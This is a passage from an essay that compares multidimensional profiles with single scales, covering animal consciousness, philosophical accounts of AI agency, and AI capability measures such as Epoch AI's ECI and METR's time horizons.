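Primates score higher than rodents on seven dimensions and equal on five, so they dominate rodents. Dung and Newen conclude that, if this holds up in further research, primates have a "higher level" of consciousness in a meaningful sense. Profiles therefore still allow talk of levels, but only for pairs like this one. Dung and Newen leave open whether all species have stronger or weaker versions of the same profile, or whether there are several families of profiles that can't be ranked against each other.

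The result for primates and rodents is fragile. A score of 0 is the default and may just mean that nobody has found evidence. The scores for evaluative intensity are 0 because nobody can yet compare the intensity of feelings between species. Rodents get 0 for unity of the self at a time because they have not passed the mirror-mark test and Dung and Newen know of no evidence that they are aware of their own bodies. New evidence about ownership could most easily change the ranking. Mice are subject to a rubber-tail illusion, in which they respond to a fake tail as if it were their own, while the evidence for a similar rubber-hand illusion in primates is weak. If further experiments raised the rodents' ownership score to 3 and left the primates' at 2, neither group would dominate the other.

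*All animals are conscious in their own way* (Kaufmann, 2024) describes the philosopher Kristin Andrews's proposal that scientists should stop asking which animals are conscious, assume they all are, and study the dimensions of consciousness. Andrews objects that looking for markers of consciousness can increase our confidence that an animal is conscious but never reduce it. This is true of Dung and Newen's scheme, which they did not design to provide strong evidence that an animal lacks consciousness. Kaufmann nevertheless prefers their approach as a middle way. Someone who agrees with Andrews could still use the part of their scheme that deals with the dimensions.

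### Missing data and human yardsticks

Irwin (2024), in *Symbolic representation by a two-dimensional matrix for profiling comparative animal behavior*, objects that nearly all the profiles researchers have proposed are theoretical constructs without data. Irwin also objects that most of them start from human experience and abilities, so their relevance is more doubtful for animals more distantly related to us.

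The first complaint clearly applies to the sketches of elephants, corvids and cephalopods. It is less fair to Dung and Newen, who cite experiments for most of their scores, but some scores go beyond what the experiments show. Rodents, for example, get the top mark for perceptual richness even though Dung and Newen know of no studies that show how fine-grained rodent perception is. Dung and Newen also warn that scoring a whole group may produce a profile that describes no actual animal, as when one species of primate passes one test and a different species passes another.

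Dung and Newen also admit that they start from human consciousness and that some bias towards humans may be unavoidable. Every dimension corresponds to something in human experience or thinking, so humans and their closest relatives can be expected to score well. They note that if perceptual richness were split into five dimensions, one for each human sense, dogs would probably beat humans on smell. Humans or other primates therefore dominate partly because of which differences the profile combines into a single dimension.

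Irwin instead starts from behaviour that anybody can observe. He watched animals from lobsters to elephants, mostly in a zoo and an aquarium in Denver and usually for 15 minutes at a time. He recorded three kinds of behaviour, which he calls volitional, interactive and self-directed. For each kind he measured what share of the time the animal spent on it, how varied it was, and how often the animal started or resumed an activity. This gave nine numbers for each species.

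These profiles contain plenty of data, but it is harder to say what the data measure. The spiny lobster scores higher than the colobus monkey on all three measures of volition. Lobsters showed volitional behaviour in 83 per cent of the one-minute intervals, compared with 58 per cent for the monkeys. Volitional behaviour here includes any movement from place to place that is not clearly a reflex, so an animal that keeps walking around its tank scores high. Irwin doesn't offer the numbers as measures of experience, and few people would conclude from them that the lobster has a richer inner life or wants more than the monkey. He also calculates the distance between any two profiles, which shows how different two animals are without ranking either above the other. The lobster and the iguana are close, at 22, while the chicken and the stork, both birds, are 146 apart.

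Hansen accepts profiles but notes that researchers disagree on the number of dimensions, with proposals of four, five, eight and ten. He also objects that a profile describes an animal at only one stage of life, usually adulthood. A caterpillar's simple eyes detect little more than light and dark, whereas the butterfly it becomes has compound eyes and a larger brain. Some species spend most of their lives as caterpillars, so for them a single "butterfly" profile would leave out most of the animal's life. Hansen proposes a series of profiles instead, although his own series for the butterfly is only illustrative.

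### Whether consciousness has degrees

Some philosophers reject degrees of consciousness, which would rule out a single scale more decisively than any list of dimensions could. Peter Carruthers argues in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that a mental state is either phenomenally conscious or not. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A patient going under an anaesthetic may be only partly awake, but there is definitely something it is like to be partly awake.

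The philosopher Andrew Lee argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023) that the most prominent objections to such degrees fail. (He is not the Lee who measured persistence with McShea.) Lee's comparison with mass in *The Light & the Room* shows one reason why Carruthers's point is not enough. Whether a thing has mass is never a matter of degree, yet some things have more mass than others. In the same way, every creature might be either definitely conscious or definitely not, and some of the conscious ones might still be more conscious than others.

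The title of Lee's essay comes from the metaphor that being conscious means having the lights on inside. The light stands for *subjectivity*, whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, and the lit room stands for *phenomenal character*, the way it feels to be that creature. Rooms can differ in many ways, and it is hard to see what it would mean for one to be "greater" than another. But it is natural to ask whether the light is brighter in some creatures than in others.

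The dimensions that Birch and colleagues propose mostly describe what a creature's consciousness is like, so they leave open whether some creatures are more conscious than others. That depends on what makes a creature conscious, which theories explain differently. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a creature is conscious if it has a central system, the workspace, that makes information available to memory, reasoning and other processes. On that theory, any difference in how conscious creatures are would depend on the workspace itself, while the information in it helps determine what their consciousness is like. Lee thinks that most theories imply that consciousness comes in degrees, but that nobody can be sure until we know which theory is right.

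Lee also argues that a property with several dimensions can still come in degrees. Health and athleticism have many dimensions, yet some people are healthier or more athletic than others. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that "more conscious" must be meaningless, but it doesn't establish a linear scale, because a property that comes in degrees may give only a partial order. A decathlete is more athletic than someone who is worse at every event, but a marathon runner and a weightlifter may have no definite order.

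The dispute is also partly about language. In *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, Lee and Mankowitz argue that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others. They note that competent English speakers disagree about whether the question is meaningful, and that both sides need to explain this disagreement.

"Barely makes sense" is therefore probably too strong. The practical case for profiles is stronger, because nobody can yet measure an animal's overall level of consciousness, and ranking animals by level would not tell us whether an elephant is in pain or how bad the pain is.

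### What carries over to wanting

Evaluative richness is the dimension closest to wanting. A rat that accepts more cold for more sugar seems to be in a state that favours the sugar and helps drive its behaviour, which is all the minimal description of wanting requires. Birch and colleagues divide evaluative richness into *evaluative bandwidth*, which is how many considerations an animal takes into account at once, and *evaluative acuity*, which is how sensitive its decisions are to small differences in them. We could use both to describe a system's wants, whether or not we think it has experiences.

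Dung and Newen's evaluative intensity matches one ordinary sense of wanting more, which is wanting something more strongly. They think intensity often matters more than richness in ethics, because how bad it is to hurt an animal depends mainly on how strongly it feels the pain. But they cannot compare intensity across species. An ethics committee choosing between a primate and a rodent would find that both have the top score for evaluative richness, and would have no information about intensity.

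The other dimensions carry over less easily. A keen sense of smell, like long-range planning, may belong in a profile of competence instead. Unity matters in one respect, because if an octopus's arms had their own perspectives, we would have to ask which of them had the wants. Consciousness itself may not carry over at all. We need a theory of desire, not a profile of consciousness, to decide whether a state must involve experience to count as a desire.

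Dung and Newen's separation of two questions is also useful for wanting, because whether a system wants anything is a different question from how varied or finely graded its wants are. But they warn that their framework does not transfer directly to machines. When a rat and a person pass the same test, their shared biology and evolutionary history make it more likely that similar processes explain both results. A machine may pass for quite different reasons. If a coding agent traded speed against accuracy as smoothly as the rats traded warmth against sugar, we would still need to find out what produced the trade-off before concluding that the agent wants either.

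## Profiles of agency for AI systems

Tests designed for animals may mislead when applied to machines, but several researchers have drawn up profiles for machines. Dung, who co-wrote the animal profiles with Newen, proposes five dimensions in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (online 2024, print 2025): goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. For most of them, he distinguishes a minimal grade from a high one.

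A system has minimal *goal-directedness* if it seeks out certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them. A bacterium qualifies, and so does a chess program, because its moves are easier to predict if we suppose that it is trying to capture the queen. The high grade requires goal-directed control, which means that the system represents how valuable each outcome is and, separately, which actions lead to which outcomes, and then chooses the action with the highest expected value. A system that acts only from habit does not meet this standard, because it has learned only which actions tend to have good results in which situations.

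*Autonomy* is the ability to function without anyone's deliberate intervention. A minimally autonomous system can start its own behaviour, as all animals can and a television can't. A highly autonomous one also learns enough to develop behaviour and goals that its designer did not intend. Dung's example is a cat, which gains new preferences over its lifetime.

*Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world through goal-directed behaviour without relying on someone else to act. A system has none if a person must act on its output. It has low efficacy if it controls its surroundings under a person's supervision, or if those surroundings are only virtual. It has high efficacy if it acts on the physical world unaided. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lacks efficacy but scores high on every other dimension of agency.

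*Planning* starts with learning that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they lead to (their instrumental value). Hard-wired sequences of actions don't count, however long they are. Reinforcement learning rewards a program for its total score over many steps, which teaches it to pass up a small reward now for a larger one later. High scores require coherent plans over long periods.

*Intentionality* is acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system does this if it can combine its beliefs flexibly, revise them given new evidence, and reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether something less demanding would be enough. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some reinforcement learning programs already act for reasons, because they represent what their actions lead to and how good the results would be. Dung replies that this is just goal-directed control,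 which his first dimension already covers.

### The gate

A system that scores zero on goal-directedness scores zero on everything else. For planning and intentionality, this follows from what the words mean. A system without goals has no long-term goals to plan for, and intentionality involves acting for reasons, which Dung takes to be connected to goals.

The link to goals is less obvious for autonomy and efficacy. Dung imagines a robot that picks its movements at random. It can knock things over without prompting or help, so strictly speaking it behaves autonomously and affects the world. Dung nevertheless gives it no credit for this, because real independence from outside control arguably means pursuing goals of one's own.

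This is a decision about how to use the words, and it affects rankings. Dung uses no numbers, but we can write 0 for absent, 1 for minimal or low and 2 for high, and list the dimensions in the order above. Suppose that without the gate the robot would score (0,1,1,0,0). A chatbot that has a goal, but needs people to prompt it and to act on its answers, might score (1,0,0,1,0). Neither dominates the other. With the gate, the robot's scores all fall to zero and the chatbot dominates it. That seems right for agency, since thrashing at random isn't acting. But all living things and many programs pass the gate, which mostly excludes things like tables and pocket calculators.

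Dung holds that the other four dimensions are conceptually independent, so a system could in principle score high on any of them and low on the rest. They would still be conceptually independent if they nearly always occurred together in practice. For example, a Go program might look many moves ahead but do nothing until somebody starts a game. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes how the dimensions on its own list reinforce one another. For instance, a system that can do more in its environment can also operate more autonomously. If such effects were strong, they would favour a linear scale over a profile.

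Learning also connects Dung's dimensions. A system needs it for high autonomy, for even minimal planning and for revising its beliefs, so a system that couldn't learn would be limited on three dimensions. A system can learn a great deal and still need prompting, however, so this doesn't refute Dung. His claim also doesn't cover the high grade of goal-directedness. It is hard to see how a system could make a coherent plan for next month without representing what its actions would lead to, and such representation is half of goal-directed control.

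### What the definition settles

At the minimal grade, Dung uses "goals", "preferences" and "wants" interchangeably. Following Dennett, he holds that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. No deeper state has to lie behind the behaviour, although Dung adds that the patterns we pick out this way are objective.

By this criterion, every agent wants something, because a system that wants nothing doesn't count as an agent. Bacteria and chess programs also have wants in the same minimal sense as cats do. Neither conclusion depends on an experiment. But if wanting requires a state of the system itself, showing that attributing wants helps predict a system's behaviour doesn't establish that it has them. Dung's minimal grade is closer to purposive behaviour than to wanting.

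The definition also allows one machine to have two quite different wants. Dung says that we can best predict large language models by attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately. To predict what a coding agent built on such a model will do next, we would do better to suppose that it is trying to finish the program. Both attributions are useful, but we can't infer from their usefulness which of them, if either, corresponds to a state inside the system.

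Dung denies that the minimal grade of agency is enough for moral status, because having it does not imply that a system's interests matter to the system in a morally relevant way.

### A chatbot and a present-day agent

Dung's example of a machine that lacks autonomy is ChatGPT as it was when he wrote, a chatbot that only produced text. It passes the gate if we grant it the goal of predicting text. It scores 0 for autonomy because it acted only when prompted, and 0 for efficacy because a person had to carry out whatever it recommended.

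Planning is less clear. Dung notes that a chatbot that can't carry knowledge from one conversation to the next is severely limited in long-term planning. But he also says that reinforcement learning, which ChatGPT's developers had used, typically gives a system some sensitivity to instrumental value. A score of 1 seems fair.

AI agents of late 2026, such as Hu's coding agents, which spent several days building a shooter game, score 1 for autonomy, up from 0. On a strict reading, they might still score 0 because somebody has to give them their task. But Dung counts the AI systems in a video game as minimally autonomous, even though somebody has to switch the game on, because they keep acting without further prompts. An agent that works for days on one task also does this.

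A score of 2 would require goals that the designers did not intend. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton observe that people still mostly set the final goals of AI agents and leave the agents to form sub-goals and plans. This is one reason to doubt that autonomy is a single spectrum. A robot might find its own way around and still rely on people to set its goals, as Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues point out in *Active Inference* (2026).

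When models choose their own goals, they choose differently from people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model varied little. These results don't justify a score of 2, although choosing differently from people isn't the same as lacking autonomy, and newer models may do better.

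Efficacy has also risen from 0 to at least 1, because the agent edits files and runs programs itself. Dung gives AI systems in video games low efficacy because their environment is only virtual. A coding agent's environment is virtual too, but if the agent changes a hospital's booking software, it affects what happens in the hospital. Dung reserves the high grade for systems that act directly on the physical world without help or monitoring, so the agent's score depends partly on whether acting through software counts as acting directly.

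The case for raising planning from 1 to 2 is strong. Dung doesn't say how long a plan must be, but several days of coordinated work on one program should count. But the software around the model may predetermine the cycle of planning, coding and testing. Since Dung excludes hard-wired sequences, the agent should get credit for what it puts into each plan, not for going through the cycle.

#### Goal-directed control

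It is still disputed whether such an agent has goal-directed control, which would raise its first score from 1 to 2. To find out, Dung suggests examining the algorithm or running an outcome devaluation experiment. Examining the algorithm is difficult with a language model because nobody programmed in a step that weighs the values of outcomes, and if training produced one, researchers would have to find it.

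*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* provides some evidence of both kinds. The researchers had a fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run, so it could pursue one thing for the sake of another. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

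This is a little like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, except that nothing lost its value during a run and the model usually left the useless key alone. The researchers also recovered a rough map of the grid, including the goal's approximate position, from the model's internal activity. That suggests the model represents the outcome, but not that it represents the outcome's value.

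*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) tested whether agents use the information that should decide their actions. Their final actions followed this information and failed when the researchers removed or scrambled it, so the agents were not just repeating a favourite action. But for control to be goal-directed, the value of the outcome must also help guide the choice.

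Even a successful devaluation test would be hard to interpret. If you tell a coding agent that nobody needs the feature it is building, it will probably stop. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses a similar problem with claims that models are anxious or addicted. A model may give the responses its training text makes likely, without any process like the human one. The paper reviews 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and finds that none had excluded this explanation.

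Training text presumably contains many examples of people who drop a task when they hear that it is pointless. Schulz and Scheuber think better evidence will come from states that arise from what happens to a machine and that are not described in its input. In a devaluation test of this kind, the agent would discover from the results of its own actions that an outcome was no longer worth having.

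#### Intentionality

*AI Wellbeing* argues that some language agents act for reasons. These agents keep files that record their beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary language, and they use a language model to plan their actions based on those beliefs and desires. We can therefore read what look like an agent's reasons in its files.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that producing the right words does not make a system an agent. A recording of a witness contains the same words as the testimony, but only the witness is answerable to the norms of testifying. The paper contends that systems built on optimisation cannot respond to norms at all, and that their resemblance to agents breaks down in new situations, under hostile pressure and when objectives conflict.

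People also behave badly under pressure, so such failures don't show that a system has no reasons. Dung's conditions are also different, because they require beliefs and reflection. An agent that criticises its own plan in writing and then changes the plan seems to be reflecting on its reasons. Dung accepts verbal reasoning as evidence, along with methods that track a system's internal representations. Those methods matter because the reasons an agent writes down may not be the ones that produce its behaviour.

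The chatbot's profile is (1,0,0,1,?), where the question mark stands for intentionality. The agent's profile is (1,1,1,2,?), or (2,1,1,2,?) if it has goal-directed control. In either case the agent dominates the chatbot, as long as its intentionality is no lower than the chatbot's, which seems a safe assumption.

Going by what Dung says about mammals, a rat would score 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy and 1 for planning, which puts it ahead of the agent on the first two and behind on the third. If these scores are right, neither matches or exceeds the other on every dimension, however the disputes about goal-directed control and intentionality are resolved.

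### Other lists of dimensions

The same chatbot gets a different profile from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Their dimensions are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, which is the range of tasks a system can handle. Each has levels from 0 to 5. They scored four systems, here in the same order of dimensions:

- AlphaGo, a program that plays Go: (3,1,2,1)
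- ChatGPT-3.5, which only produces text: (2,2,3,3)
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer language model, with tools: (3,3,4,3)
- a Waymo self-driving car: (4,4,4,2)

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT a score of 2 for both autonomy and efficacy, where Dung's grades give it 0. The two accounts agree about what the chatbot does, but Dung excludes influence that passes through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count it, so on their account a chatbot that affects what its users decide has some efficacy.

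Dominance ranks only three of the six pairs. It does not rank Claude against the Waymo car, for instance, because the car is more autonomous and efficacious but handles a narrower range of tasks. Without generality, which is not on Dung's list, dominance would rank five of the six pairs, and the car would come first. Whether the car has more agency than Claude therefore depends on whether generality is part of agency.

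One of these dimensions, efficacy, is itself a composite score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base it on how much a system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical or reachable only through people. A system with near-complete control of a simulation scores 3, and so does one with a minor impact on a physical environment. They describe the scores as a rough guide and say the weightings may need adjusting. The single score may be enough for a regulator who wants a quick estimate of risk, but a profile could also show how these two systems differ.

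Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, leave out generality because they want to measure agency separately from intelligence. They complain that tests of AI agents usually mix the two. Their dimensions are:

- *Preference rigidity*: how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks.
- *Independent operation*: how far it can proceed on reasonable assumptions without repeatedly asking for clarification.
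- *Goal persistence*: how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approaches fail.

Boddy and Joseph want to set these scores as well as measure them. They propose training simple detectors to recognise each dimension in a model's internal activity, then shifting that activity up or down with a "slider". An agent that runs critical infrastructure might be given low rigidity, low independence and high persistence. If each slider changed only its own dimension, that would be good evidence that the dimensions can vary independently within a single model. They have not yet tested the proposal.

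Most of these ideas go back to *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which lists four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency. One of them, *underspecification*, is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. For example, a search engine leaves its user to choose and read the papers for a literature review, while a more agentic system would need only the topic to produce the review.

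The table matches the four lists approximately.

| What varies | Chan and colleagues | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Boddy and Joseph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of goals | Goal-directedness | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal persistence |
| Working without detailed direction | Underspecification | Autonomy | Autonomy | Independent operation |
| Effect on the world | Directness of impact | Efficacy | Efficacy | – |
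| Planning | Long-term planning | Planning | Part of goal complexity | – |
| Acting for reasons | – | Intentionality | – | – |
| Range of tasks | – | – | Generality | – |
| Stability of preferences | – | – | – | Preference rigidity |

Only the first two rows are full, and even the entries in the first row measure different things. Goal complexity largely reflects competence, because it depends on how difficult a goal the system can handle. Goal persistence depends on whether the system keeps trying. A weak system might pursue a simple goal for days, while a more capable one might give up at the first obstacle.

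### Whether the lists describe agency or serve a purpose

Because the lists differ, one could object that each reflects the purpose it was written for. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote for people who govern AI, and each of their dimensions bears on what kind of oversight a system needs. Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate harms. They did not list autonomy separately because it combines things they wanted to keep apart. For example, many factory robots run without an operator for long periods but affect only the product they were built to make.

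The choice of dimensions depends on the purpose of the profile. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook uses eight dimensions to explain how video recommendation systems can harm their users. People tend to recognise agents by features such as bodies and self-propelled movement. A recommendation system has neither, but it is good at learning what will keep someone watching, so its users may not notice that it is working against their goals. Crook needs embodiment as a dimension to explain this.

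Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, addresses legal and moral questions. The typology uses categories rather than degrees, classifying agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, organise existing tests of AI agents along five dimensions. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) has seven dimensions, including a social one that covers contacting people unprompted. Chai and Railton also use seven, and say that definitions of agency vary with their purposes.

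If so, perhaps no profile describes agency itself. A regulator and a biologist could score the same system differently, and both could be right.

Dung can reply that he already defends his five dimensions by their usefulness. He argues, for example, that they fit established uses of the word "agency", that researchers can test for them, and that they reveal more than accounts on which only humans are agents or accounts on which nearly all animals and AI systems are. Longin (2020) made a similar complaint about such accounts in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, but proposed a single scale from minimal agency to agency based on intentional mental states. A chatbot that acquired tools might gain a lot of efficacy without moving up that scale, but a profile would record the change.

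We can read Dung's defence in two ways, and he is neutral between them. On the pragmatic reading, usefulness is all we should ask of an account of agency. This reading concedes most of the objection, because someone with a different purpose may need different dimensions. On the metaphysical reading, an account is useful because it captures what agency is, so its usefulness is evidence that it is true. But several lists of dimensions seem useful for their own purposes, and they can't all be the complete list of what agency consists in.

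The overlap between the lists is not strong evidence for the metaphysical reading either. Dung took his definition of planning from Chan and colleagues. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite both earlier papers, and Boddy and Joseph cite Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The later writers may agree with the earlier ones because they borrowed from them, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they had worked independently.

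Wong (2025) raises the more basic objection that writers on artificial agents give ethical and practical reasons for treating machines as agents but simply assume that artificial agency is possible. Dung makes this assumption openly. He says that an account that ruled out artificial agents from the start could not describe how AI systems differ in the relevant respects. That is a good reason to use the profiles for comparison, but not to conclude that a machine with high scores wants anything. Efficacy is relevant to a regulator whether or not a machine wants anything, but wanting may not require efficacy, since a person with locked-in syndrome has none and may want things as much as anyone.

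## Capability profiles and single scores in AI evaluation

The scores in a profile of agency mostly rest on one researcher's judgement of a few systems. People who evaluate the competence of AI models have much more data, because they can give the same questions to many models and count the correct answers. They have built both profiles and single scores from the results. Single scores work better for AI competence than for animal minds.

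### Two ways to build a profile

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from human abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of work on human test results, and adapt the tests to machines. Each ability is worth up to 10 points. These are their scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

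| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, since it scores higher on seven abilities and the same on three. But its profile is very uneven. It gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, though the memory tests include tasks as simple as recalling a grocery list. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the example still shows that a system can excel at something hard and fail at something easy.

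Developers can hide a gap like this. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a model without lasting memory can instead hold a whole codebase in its working memory. Someone who saw only the finished program might think the model remembered the project as a programmer would.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) begins with 18 scales for rating what a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone has moved without her knowing might get 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

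GPT-4o, a language model, used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Its ratings agreed closely with the consensus ratings of five people, with an average correlation of 0.86.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes through 50 per cent. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right, and more of the easier ones.

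Llama answered 62 per cent of these questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of the hardest ones would lower that figure to below 40 per cent without any change in the model. Its ability would stay at 4.3, because the share of correct answers at each level would not change.

A profile of abilities can also explain individual failures. Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with four abilities, (1,2,4,2), facing a question with demands of (0,4,1,0). The system will probably fail, because the demand on the second scale is 4 and its ability there is only 2. Someone comparing totals would expect it to succeed, because its abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5.

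Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings help predict which questions a model will get right. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, their predictor assigned the first a higher chance of a correct answer about 84 per cent of the time. On benchmarks new to the predictor, the figure was 75 per cent. A model's average score can't distinguish between the two questions, since it gives the same forecast for every question.

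The capability profiles of the 15 tested models sometimes cross. Larger models score higher on knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step score higher on logic and on picking out relevant information. A large model without that training may therefore score higher on knowledge but lower on logic than a small reasoning model, in which case neither dominates the other.

### Turning a profile into one number

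Hendrycks and colleagues give equal weight to the ten abilities they measure in order to reward breadth, but say other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 out of 100 with zero for memory storage and so have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile.

Reynolds (2025) makes a similar objection in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for memory storage still earns 9 points for its speed, as if speed could make up for retaining nothing. Reynolds doubts that we should call such a system generally intelligent.

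Other weights can give very different totals. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores generality from 0 to 1. Half of the score comes from sensing and movement, and the other half is an average over several kinds of reasoning. A system with full marks for reasoning and none for sensing and movement would get 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skills, so a system that lacked only those could still get 100 per cent on their scale.

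Another option is to change the kind of average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a family of averages that penalise weak abilities to different degrees. One of these is the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would tie at 0, although GPT-5 is far better at mathematics and reasoning. The geometric mean avoids the ordinary average's problem of giving amnesia too little weight, but it hides nearly all of the progress between the two models.

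Weights can also be hidden inside a single dimension. Lassiter and Bent describe a measure of how well an agent uses its tools, which gives 1 point for the best use of a tool and subtracts 1 for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool. An agent that chooses well once and ignores a better tool twice scores zero, as does an agent that chooses well once and misuses a tool once. This weighting reflects a judgment that one misuse is as bad as two missed opportunities, and a reader who sees only the final score won't know that.

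### Two single scores that work well

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids having to weight abilities by hand. It estimates how capable models are and how hard benchmarks are at the same time, using a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the basic approach. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

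1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results it has, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI puts the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI at the same difficulty, 145.4, but with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should score about 59 per cent on the first and 72 per cent on the second. In November 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. At that level the formula predicts 91 per cent on WeirdML and more than 99 per cent on ARC-AGI, so a benchmark like ARC-AGI is no longer useful for comparing the best models. Epoch AI's index addresses this by linking easier and harder benchmarks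 through models tested on both. By mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

METR's time horizon is based on the same kind of curve, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes human experts, not by the models' own scores. METR fits the curve to the logarithm of those times, so going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty. A horizon is easier to interpret than an ECI score because it is in hours.

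Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than any particular horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do so many of METR's tasks at the time that few hard ones were left to measure it with.

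The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

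Both scores are useful despite these problems. They let us compare models released years apart, and they show how fast AI is improving, which is hard to see from a profile with 18 dimensions. The order they give can also be fairly robust. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapted the ECI method to computer science research tasks and found that its index ranked AI agents in almost the same order as the share of tasks they passed did.

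The distances between scores are less trustworthy than their order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ because the size of a step on either scale depends on assumptions in its statistical model. A rise from 140 to 150 need not be the same improvement as one from 160 to 170.

A single score also hides differences between domains. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an overall ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Someone choosing a model to write code would have done better to look at the separate scores.

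Models may perform differently on work that is hard to grade. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new tests for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

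### Why one number captures so much

One number can summarize a model's results on dozens of benchmarks because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In Epoch AI's analysis, the median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks was 0.79 when the benchmarks were of the same type and 0.68 when they were of different types.

Psychologists have long known of a similar pattern in people. Those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Charles Spearman called the common factor behind these scores *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in this tradition refers to correlations between abilities, not just to having many of them.

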